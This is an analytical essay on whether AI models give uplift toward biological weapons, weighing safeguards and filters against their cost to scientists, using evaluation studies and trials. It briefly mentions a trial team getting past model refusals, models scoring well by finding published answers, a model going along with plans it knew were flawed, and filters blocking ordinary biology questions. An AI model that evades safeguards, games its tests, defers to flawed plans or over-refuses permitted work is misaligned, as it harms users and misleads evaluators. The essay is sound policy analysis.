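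In biology, the equivalent defences are checks on people who buy dangerous materials or order DNA. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that bioterrorists will probably find some use for language models, but deny that this makes bioterrorism an AI risk "any more than it is an internet risk". Restricting dangerous materials would help whether an attacker used a chatbot, a search engine or a textbook. In the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they add that open models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most, so restricting access gains little time. They would use that time to improve screening of DNA orders, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps.

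This is a strong case for checks on materials, which people on the other side of the dispute also want. It is a weaker case against safeguards on models, because the two can work together. The forecasters' more hopeful figure of 0.4% assumed both. Email filters can also miss thousands of messages without disaster, whereas a single missed order might lead to an epidemic.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers, unlike businesses, can skip the slow process of adopting new technology. They also call the American government's record on the defences they favour underwhelming. Their argument shows where governments should have invested, but not that a capable model is safe to release before those defences are in place.

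### Who gains from the warnings

Much of the evidence for danger comes from companies that sell the models, and outsiders often cannot check it. In September 2026, Combs reported in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* that critics accuse AI companies of generating panic to show how powerful their products are. Anthropic had just published its account of the users it had blocked. One had asked Claude for help with a grant application to study a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic said the institution involved was part of the reason for concern but did not explain why. There may be good security reasons for leaving this out, but many legitimate scientists apply for grants to study viruses, so readers have to take the company's word that this request was sinister.

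The press can amplify such claims. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) observed that headlines about chatbots give the impression that any malicious person can now obtain a sophisticated biological weapon. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), who have both long worked on weapons policy, argue in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that such imagined attacks distract the United States from present dangers, such as Russia's use of a chemical agent in Ukraine and China's rethinking of biological warfare. They concede that worries about AI may be valid, but want a proper threat assessment before those worries draw attention away from known threats. They also suggest that companies pay for better data. The American government stopped funding a University of Maryland database on violent groups' use of unconventional weapons in 2024, and the team can no longer maintain it.

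A company can profit from a warning that is also true, however, and commercial interests exist on both sides. Peppin and colleagues include employees of Cohere and Mistral, which develop language models and could face extra costs if governments decided such models were dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor write that self-interested companies were among the opponents of California's AI safety bill. These interests don't refute the review, the case against the bill or Anthropic's warnings.

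The companies have also published results that make their models look less dangerous. Anthropic reported that every protocol in its expert trial contained a critical error, a finding that a company trying to exaggerate the danger would be unlikely to publicize. In another Anthropic test, biologists used its Mythos model to plan a catastrophic attack, and one evaluator said the model had suggested steps that "would actually guarantee failure". The charge of self-interest is most persuasive where a company gives a conclusion without the methods, as Anthropic did with Claude 3's "minor uplift". It is much less persuasive against the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, who reported their design and numbers and found no benefit from AI.

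## The view that precautions are due even without proof

Some people accept most of the sceptics' criticisms and still want safeguards. On this view, nobody has shown that AI models give novices dangerous uplift, but nobody can exclude it any longer either, so developers should put safeguards in place first and then develop better tests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave this reasoning for the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said the company wasn't claiming to know that the model was risky, but "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out".

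The precautionary rule shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must apply safeguards unless there is evidence that the model is safe. Under the six-step test of Kapoor and colleagues, people who say that a model adds risk must produce the evidence. The two approaches lead to opposite conclusions only when a model is neither plainly harmless nor plainly dangerous, and most of the argument about present models concerns such cases.

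### From Opus 4 to ChatGPT agent

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included this rule before the company had to apply it. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the policy required stronger protections both for models that had reached a capability threshold and for models that Anthropic had not yet determined were "sufficiently far below" it. The threshold at issue in May 2025 was similar to the current CB-1 test but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

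Anthropic had concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released a few months before Opus 4, didn't need the stronger protections, but warned that coming models might. It then reported that Opus 4 did clearly better on some proxy tasks. Anthropic called its response "precautionary and provisional" and said it hadn't determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, writing that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) takes that passage as its starting point.

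ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a package of measures. Its filters block only a narrow class of requests and answers. A bounty scheme rewards people who find ways around the filters, and more than 100 security controls guard against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic aimed the filters at help with long, end-to-end weapons work beyond what is possible without language models, not at single facts that anyone can look up. The design therefore follows the idea of marginal risk, even though nobody had measured that risk.

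Another reason Anthropic moved early was to test and refine the protections before it depended on them. In September 2025 it said it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory trial to find out whether models help people with real experiments. It added that its own staff disagreed about the size of the risk, and even about whether anyone could estimate it.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate software for a user. In the system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model, OpenAI said it would treat the system as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. It acknowledged that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

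Taken literally, that wording would justify precautions even for a pocket calculator, since there is no definitive evidence that calculators help terrorists either. A precaution is justified only if there is some positive reason to suspect danger and that suspicion has not been dispelled. OpenAI had such a reason, because it had earlier judged that deep research could help experts.

### The 2026 judgments

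In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the public, has filters that block much of biology, and Claude Mythos 5, for vetted users, has some of those filters lifted. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it was "difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes" the CB-1 threshold. It treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities because the test results were consistent with a model that gives specific, actionable information and saves even experts substantial time. In the card's conclusions on biology, Anthropic (2026) added that outside experts' assessments, and the model's strength compared with predecessors it had not cleared, would lead to this classification "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary".

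Anthropic reasoned the same way in September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. It had "conservatively treated" earlier models as CB-1, and it gave the new model the same treatment because that model was generally more capable. But the card's opening summary reads "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", and anyone who reads only the summary will mistake a precaution for a finding. People who think the danger has already risen can then cite the classification as evidence, even though much of it reflects how the company handles doubt.

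For CB-2, by contrast, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". In one planning exercise, two of three teams of general biologists using the model outperformed every specialist team using it. But the model rarely produced new ideas and often went along with plans after detecting flaws in them, and nobody could check whether its designs would work. Anthropic placed the model near the threshold, judging that it could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and might already replace world-class experts in a few areas.

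Anthropic decided that the model fell short of the threshold, though under its approach to CB-1 a model near the threshold would have counted as over it. The company still added safeguards, with new filters on advanced biology for Fable 5 and a promise of vetted access to Mythos 5. It rated the remaining catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model. In September it found Mythos 5.1 only modestly better and kept the restrictions.

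The filters protect the public however the model is labelled, but if crossing a threshold doesn't determine what a company does, outsiders can't use the threshold to predict what it will do next time. Anthropic also admits that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the unrestricted model, for instance by stealing the weights, which would bypass the filters on users' questions.

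### Weak tests and justified precautions

Soon after the release of Opus 4, Ho and Berg, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI companies. Question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had already outperformed human experts on most of the public benchmarks.

A low score on such a test is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because the questions leave out much of what makes laboratory work difficult. The tests could therefore show that the weak models of 2023 added little risk, but they can't settle whether strong models add more. Anthropic could not rule out the danger partly because its models had begun to score too high for these tests to rule it out.

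Ho and Berg could say little about many of the other tests because the companies had published few details. In one Anthropic planning trial, the threshold for "significant additional risk" was five times the score of the group with only internet access. That group scored 25%, which would put the threshold at 125%, but the company did not state the maximum possible score. Explaining the scoring would give an attacker little help. The tests also did little to address the sceptics' main objections, which concern hands-on skill and access to a laboratory.

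Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still found Anthropic "largely justified" in its precautions, because the tests showed that the danger was plausible and left too much uncertainty to dismiss it.

The second conclusion depends on how much of a burden the precautions impose, which they didn't estimate. A plausible danger is enough to justify a precaution that imposes little burden. The filters on Opus 4 were meant to be narrow, and Anthropic expected them to affect legitimate questions only occasionally. The same reasoning wouldn't automatically justify the filters on Fable 5 a year later, which blocked questions about nearly all of biology. By then Anthropic had stronger evidence of what its model could do for experts, but it also had to justify a much larger burden.

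The review also shows that a voluntary rule applies unevenly. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk. A company that hasn't tested can't rule out the risk, so by precautionary reasoning it should face the strictest safeguards. In practice, the burden falls only on companies that test and publish, which gives the others a reason not to test.

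### How long should policy wait for evidence?

Researchers disagree in much the same way about AI legislation. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani, who helped write the marginal-risk framework, and colleagues argue that scientific understanding should guide policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Governments could encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect independent researchers who probe the models.

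Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept the value of evidence but worry that governments will set the standard of proof too high and so neglect risks that are hard to measure or have no precedent. They also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They think AI regulation should first aim to make risks easier to find and study, and they list 15 ways to do so, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

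These proposals overlap so much that a government could adopt most of both lists. But while the evidence is still coming in, Bommasani and colleagues worry more about policy built on hype, and Casper and colleagues worry more about delay.

Biological risk gives some support to the second concern. Deaths from smoking accumulated for decades until the statistics were overwhelming, but an epidemic that happens once in several hundred years produces no such record in advance. The comparison with the tobacco industry is weaker in another respect, since tobacco companies played down a danger they knew about, while the leading AI companies advertise this one. That invites the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the risk, but Ho and Berg note that a developer may also test or report too little, to avoid the friction that safeguards bring. Either suspicion is a reason to have outsiders do the testing,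 which both papers favour.

Casper and colleagues' argument supports disclosure and testing more directly than it supports blocking. Requiring a company to publish its test results doesn't hinder biologists' work, so it takes little proof to justify. Blocking needs more proof because a filter that stops a virologist's question hinders her work from the first day.

### What the safeguards cost biologists

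Fable 5 is the best-documented case of that drawback. Anthropic launched it with almost all biology questions blocked and conceded at the time that its safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected questions "(sometimes comically) broad". In Anthropic's own apps, blocked questions went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so users still got an answer. Developers who had built Fable 5 into their own software got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback.

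In August Anthropic said the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months. It had since revised the filter, and in its own tests the change cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and classroom biology should now get through. The filter still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

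The company argues in its defence that dangerous and useful work can look the same. Researchers who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. A malicious expert can present a request as ordinary research. This overlap is a good reason to expect false alarms, but it doesn't show how many are worth accepting. The 85% figure doesn't help much either, because it counts diverted questions rather than delayed experiments or abandoned projects.

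One way to estimate the loss to scientists is to measure it against the next best alternative, as researchers do with uplift. A biologist whose question goes to an Opus model loses only what Fable 5 would have added. The same gap between the models determines how much the filter protects anyone. The better Fable 5 is than Opus at biology, the more harm the filter may prevent and the more it withholds from science. Anthropic says that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities they could not find anywhere else, so by its own reasoning the loss to honest biologists is probably large.

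Vetted access is supposed to solve this by giving the stronger model to people whose identity and purpose the company has checked. Anthropic announced such a programme with Mythos 5 in June. On 27 August, its *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the company had enrolled the first participants, in a scheme it was developing with the US government. The announcement also offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but biologists and chemists would still be limited to Opus models. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said the company still expected to open enrolment "soon". Vetted access had therefore reached only a few people nearly three months after it was announced, although the restriction took effect at once.

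A company that decides which biologists may use its best model also has a conflict of interest if it does biology itself. According to *Anthropic Sets Up Biology Lab To Ramp Up Its AI Drug Plans*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic has built its own wet lab and said in June that it intended to start drug programmes. A spokesperson said the lab was not specifically for drug discovery. Nothing in the report suggests that Anthropic restricts outsiders to gain an advantage, and it presumably loses paying customers because of the filters. But the possibility is a reason to give someone else, such as the government partner, a say in who gets access.

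The filters also made the model harder to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sent flagged prompts to Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch only in a separate log. Evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. Clearer labelling would fix this, but the side effect is awkward for a position that promises better tests later.

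### Is there a way out?

A safeguard adopted because a danger can't be ruled out should be removed once the danger is ruled out. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold, and Kaplan mentioned the same possibility in an interview with TIME. A year later the company was assigning CB-1 by default, and it treated its failure to clear one model as a reason not to clear the next.

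Proving the absence of an effect is also hard. Even the trial by Hong and colleagues could not exclude a doubling of the success rate. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of each group succeeded, a trial would need roughly 460 people per group, about six times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of excluding a doubling. By the time such a trial ended, developers would have released stronger models, and the result would not cover them.

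Safeguards can also weaken a developer's motive to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says that when it has already put the necessary protections in place, it may go into less detail on this question, because the answer matters less to its overall assessment. That is a sensible use of a safety team's time, but it doesn't help biologists who want the answer.

Supporters of the rule can fairly reply that it does not require precautions for every model, since Anthropic cleared Sonnet 3.7 under it. The revised filter also shows that a developer can block fewer harmless questions, by learning to tell them from harmful ones, without settling whether the model is dangerous. And a scientist wrongly refused can use another model or apply for access, while nobody can undo an epidemic. This last reply is strong against a single scientist's complaint but weaker against the combined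 delays, since people can also die when a medicine arrives a year late.

A developer can also stop treating the question as yes or no. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out a different threshold, for models that automate AI research, and that doing so required subjective assessments. It had therefore committed to publishing a sabotage risk report with every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Outsiders can dispute the individual steps of such a report more easily than a bare statement that a company can't rule something out.

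None of this makes clear when the rule would stop applying. A developer would have to state in advance how large an uplift a test must rule out, and with what confidence, for the restrictions to end. It could also set a date on which they lapse unless it renews them and explains why. Even then, a trial that cleared last year's models would lift the restrictions only on those models, and the biologists who object to the filters mostly want the newest one.

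## What written tests and planning trials show

Most of the evidence about uplift comes from studies in which people answer questions about laboratory work or write a plan that nobody will carry out. These studies are cheaper and safer than experiments in a wet lab (a laboratory where people handle real biological material), and developers can repeat them with each new model. AI made no clear difference in the first trials but a large difference in later ones, although the plans people wrote with its help still contained serious errors.

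### The first trials

The RAND and OpenAI trials that Peppin and colleagues reviewed tested models from 2023, so their results are out of date. They still show how much a trial's design affects its outcome.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked teams of three researchers to play violent groups planning a biological attack. They wrote four scenarios and gave each one to three teams. One team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two language models, which RAND identified only as A and B. The 12 teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

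Mouton and colleagues combined the biology and operations scores by taking the square root of their product, so that a high operations score couldn't make up for a very low biology score. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations. Its combined score was 2.37, compared with 2.88 for an ordinary average.

Plans from teams with a model scored 3.30 on average, compared with 3.52 for plans from teams with the internet alone. If the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the lowest score that counted as satisfactory. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. The trial could therefore have missed a modest benefit, but it would probably have detected an improvement large enough to turn bad plans into workable ones.

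The models' safeguards explain part of the result. Model A refused many detailed questions, and most of its users went back to searching the web. Results from three extra teams also suggested that the people mattered more than the models. Two of these teams knew little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among the 15, although both teams had a model. The third team was skilled at getting past refusals and scored highest, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its success in biology mainly to close reading of published research. The judges also did not formally discuss its plan, and such discussion lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. With a similar reduction, the plan would not have ranked first.

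OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of individuals instead of teams. It involved 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone had up to five hours for five research tasks, one for each stage from idea to release. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which came from participants with GPT-4.

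With GPT-4, the experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers make this correction because 20 comparisons at the usual 5% level should produce one false alarm on average even if there is no effect. According to a footnote, the difference would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy. The finding of no significant effect therefore depends partly on how many outcomes the company chose to test. OpenAI itself argued that such corrections are poorly suited to safety tests, because they guard against false alarms when a missed danger may be worse.

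The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students had the public version and lost time to its refusals, so the experts' larger gain doesn't show that expertise makes a model more useful. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both trials were so limited that people should use them mainly to design better research. That is even more true now that much stronger models have replaced the ones tested.

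### The Virology Capabilities Test

By 2025 developers relied heavily on written tests that a model can take by itself. Of the common ones, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which tests troubleshooting, is probably the closest to practical work. Its questions often include an image, and SecureBio tried to write questions that nobody could answer just by looking them up. Ho and Berg thought it much more informative about real risk than two other popular tests. One of those resembles a science quiz. The other includes questions in which the model must find errors the designers inserted into published protocols, but an attacker could just read the correct version.

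Novices with only the internet scored about 5%, while novices with AI scored 28% and expert virologists averaged 22% in their own specialties. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that preceded Mythos 5, scored 57% working alone, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48%, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview.

These percentages are low because the scoring is all or nothing. Each question lists several statements, and a person or model gets credit only for choosing every true one and no false ones. Suppose a question has five statements and someone has the same independent chance of judging each correctly. A score of 22% then means getting 74% of the statements right, 28% means 77%, and 57% means 89%. On these assumptions, experts know far more than their score suggests, and novices with AI are only slightly ahead of them. Novices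 with the internet alone would get about 55% of statements right, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Anthropic used the experts' average as its threshold of concern on this test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already exceeded it, although Anthropic had decided the model didn't need stronger protections. By May 2025 Anthropic considered the test saturated because all the models it compared had passed the human baseline. A month later, Ho and Berg didn't count it as saturated, presumably because the models were still far from a perfect score. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the test was still useful for comparing models but could no longer show that a new one was too weak to worry about.

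### The planning trial with Claude Opus 4

A test that a model takes alone doesn't measure what a person can do with it. Anthropic therefore ran a trial with people for the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against detailed criteria.

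| Resources | Average score | Ratio to internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but the company considered it too close to the limit to rule out danger. That caution was sensible because the groups were small and their averages had margins of 11 to 13 percentage points. If the internet group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, which is well within its margin, the ratio for Opus 4 would have been above 3.

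The gain is far larger than any in the 2024 trials, probably in part because the model is better. The absence of refusals and the different task and scoring may also explain some of it. All the participants made critical errors. A plan can earn 63% of the marks and still fail, because it gets credit for each correct step, while an attack may need every essential step to be correct.

Few other developers were publishing such trials. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 table, *Human uplift trials*, has an entry for Anthropic and "None" for six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The table seems to cover only recent models, since OpenAI had run its GPT-4 trial and Meta had run one for Llama 3.

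### Novices with a choice of models

In February 2026 researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a broader study of novices, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The study used eight sets of tasks, all on paper or a computer. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered the written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, usually one each. Participants using AI could compare several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it was released, Claude Opus 4.

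Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so they increase faster than accuracy does. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, which is closer to three and a half times. The effect is still large, and even the bottom of the interval is well above 1, the value that would mean no effect.

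Expert scores were available for four of the eight task sets, and novices with AI beat experts without it on three. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, the novices averaged 41% and the experts 31%. On a molecular biology test, the experts did better, 33% to 25%. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to 90, so it is unknown how the two groups would compare with equal time.

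The groups were also small. Most written questions went to only two participants each, so the results depend heavily on the same ten people. Some participants had tested language models before, which may have made them better than most novices at using one. Many were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat by using AI. It may also have given them little reason to persist with hard questions without AI.

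AI brought no benefit on one long virology design task, where the group without it scored 58% and the group with it 53%. Everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed much of the models' advantage, because nobody had to search for the paper. A participant in the RAND trial similarly complained that the model "just saves time". The virology result is weak evidence, since about 15 people did the task and their instructions accidentally left out a section. But it suggests some of the uplift on other tasks came from finding information faster, which matters less to an attacker who has months to look.

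On most tests, the models did better alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology questions, for instance, models alone scored 49%, about twice the novices' score. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. In a written test, someone can match a model's score by copying its answers, so the study may understate what a more trusting novice would score on the same questions.

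Copying answers would be riskier in real work, where nobody marks them. When participants said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%. AI therefore made people more accurate and somewhat better at judging their own answers, but they were still certain of many wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues also reported that about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, and concluded that the safeguards hardly hinder misuse. That conclusion goes too far, because the figure counts people who didn't mention a problem, whether or not they had one. A test question about a failed experiment is also easier for a model to treat as innocent than an explicit request for help with a weapon.

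### Plans by trained biologists

In its 2026 trials, Anthropic gave its models to people with much more training. In one trial, participants wrote protocols for a virology task and graders counted the critical errors. According to *Section 2*, protocols written with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 5.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Opus 4.6. On a separate measure of how much of the task was right, the group without AI scored 27% and Mythos Preview, working alone as an agent, scored 68%. As in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the model's own score was the highest.

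Opus 4.6 made more errors than Opus 4.5, even though it is newer. Either the count varies a good deal by chance, or a generally better model isn't always better at this task. The fall to 4.3 errors is therefore not good evidence of a steady trend that will reach zero on a predictable date.

The average is also a poor guide to how often someone would write a protocol with no critical errors. If errors occurred independently and at a constant rate, about one protocol in 700 would have none when the average was 6.6, and about one in 70 when it was 4.3. Cutting errors by a third would therefore make an error-free protocol ten times as likely, but almost every protocol in a small trial would still contain errors. Real errors probably cluster, since people who misunderstand one step are likely to misunderstand others, and that would make error-free protocols more common than these figures suggest.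 A protocol with no errors on paper could still fail in the laboratory.

In another exercise, participants planned a catastrophic attack from start to finish. The graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. More than a dozen outside experts also put questions to Mythos Preview, and their median rating of its help was 2 out of 4. They found that it saved meaningful time but didn't consistently produce new insights, according to *Section 2*. This fits the error counts, since a model can speed up an expert's work without making the result reliable.

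Anthropic said in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. Opus 5 roughly matched Mythos 5 on automated biology tests and slightly beat it on some. Although Anthropic relies on such tests, it judged Mythos 5 more capable of helping with novel weapons, based on additional evidence.

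### Why a low score is more informative

Written tests leave out much of what makes laboratory work difficult, so a high score is more ambiguous than a low one. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five models is dangerous, that a dangerous model passes a written test 95% of the time, and that a harmless one passes 70% of the time. A model that fails then has only a 4% chance of being dangerous, down from 20%, while a model that passes has about a 25% chance. If harmless models improve until they also pass 95% of the time, either result leaves the chance at 20%.

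Some high scores are ambiguous for simpler reasons. Anthropic discovered that models could do very well on one set of computational tasks for Opus 4 by finding published answers instead of working through the problem. Opus 4 also averaged 45% on a set of questions about unusual biological engineering. SecureBio's researchers guessed that human experts would get about 10%, but nobody had tested any. Anthropic said it was unclear what score should count as a pass, and used the questions only to check whether the new model was much better than the previous one.

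A low score is reassuring only if the test has brought out what the model can do. Model A's refusals in the RAND trial made it look less useful than it would have been to someone who could get past them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, two of the four models that attempted the long virology task without a human refused most or all of it, and each refusal counted as zero. The marking also has to be reliable. Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below Anthropic's threshold of 27, but the company said that the human grading was too variable to trust.

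High scores are still some evidence that models could help amateurs. Ho and Berg thought that models outscoring experts on the Virology Capabilities Test made this more credible, because the questions are hard and concern practical problems. The later trials strengthen that case by showing that both novices and trained biologists do better on written tasks with a model than with the internet alone. Laboratory trials can test whether that advantage lasts when people have to carry out the work.

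### Unpublished methods and the developer's thresholds

Outsiders can check some of this evidence much better than the rest. Zhang and colleagues published their scores, time limits and many of their own mistakes, and RAND published every team's score. Anthropic published the averages and thresholds for its planning trial but not the marking scheme, so readers can't tell whether the extra marks came from the steps that usually stop an attacker or from easier ones. Plans written with a model's help might earn many more marks for being longer and tidier without being much more dangerous. OpenAI had raised a similar doubt about its own completeness scores, because GPT-4 tends to write down more detail than people do.

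Keeping the marking scheme secret may be justified, because a list of the most important steps could help an attacker, but it limits how far readers can rely on the 2.53 figure. Deloitte also revised the scheme between models and rescored Sonnet 3.7 at 1.53. Without seeing what changed, outsiders can't tell how much a ratio depends on the version used.

Anthropic's upper thresholds may also have been impossible to reach in this trial. Ho and Berg calculated that one would have required a score of 125%, and the alternative, a gain of 80 percentage points, would have required 105%. If marks stopped at 100%, no model could have reached either, however dangerous it was. Only the lower threshold of 2.8, which would have required a score of 70%, would have been within reach.

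Anthropic acknowledged that written trials are much weaker evidence than real attempts, and said it had chosen conservative thresholds. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that nobody knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous. It used a score of 8 out of 10 as a working threshold and found that more people reached it with GPT-4 than without on almost every task, though the increase wasn't statistically significant. These thresholds are reasonable judgment calls, but the companies making them also bear the cost of any safeguards that follow. Outside evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute have less at stake, but Ho and Berg found that these evaluators tested models less often and sometimes didn't name the models, which makes it hard to check a company's results against theirs.

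A threshold stated as a ratio also depends on the internet baseline. If better web searches raised the internet group's score from 25% to 40%, the ratio for a model whose users score 63% would fall from about 2.5 to about 1.6. The model would look safer, although its users would be as capable as before.

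## What laboratory trials show

It is much less clear whether the advantage on written tasks carries over to laboratory work, and only one large trial has tested this. The AI group did no better on the full set of core tasks, but it got further on most individual steps. Researchers who later reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat records concluded that wrong advice from the models, as well as poor laboratory skill, probably explains some of the failures.

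### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial that Hong and colleagues reported. Between late June and late August 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions each. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and 81% were undergraduates. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI models before an independent statistician randomly assigned them to groups.

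The participants attempted five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and getting cells to produce a virus that does not cause disease and cannot reproduce by itself. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring RNA.

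Each task came with a goal but no method. Participants had to find a procedure, pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked, and staff trained them only in safety. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one, and the team had registered its main comparison before the work began.

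The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. The organizers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified the cloning, and let participants do the tasks separately, so nobody had to use the product of one task in the next. The AI group's models also had no safety classifiers. In other ways the trial was harder, because participants could not study the tasks outside the sessions, message anyone for advice, or continue after eight weeks. Passing all three core tasks therefore did not show that a person could make a virus on their own, and those who failed might have succeeded with more time.

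### Results by task

Hong and colleagues counted all 153 people in their main analysis, including those who dropped out:

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
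| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |

Every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The AI group did better at two of the three core tasks but slightly worse at completing all three, which is possible because the same person had to succeed at each. The percentages imply that 14 people produced the virus with AI and nine without it. Only four of the 14 completed all three tasks, compared with five of the nine. Most of the others had probably not completed cloning, since participants had to keep cells alive before they could attempt virus production.

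The cell culture results are the best evidence that AI helped. In the full analysis, the AI group did better, but the difference narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). In a second analysis, limited to the 128 people who completed at least 35 sessions (64 in each group), 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (p = 0.025).

The second result is barely statistically significant. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only whether AI helped, and a two-sided test would roughly double the p-value to 0.05. They also did not correct for testing several tasks, because they considered each task a separate skill. Leaving out people who stopped attending can bias a comparison if AI affected who stayed. That seems unlikely to explain this result, because the exclusion removed 13 people from the AI group and 12 from the internet group, including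 two from each group who had succeeded.

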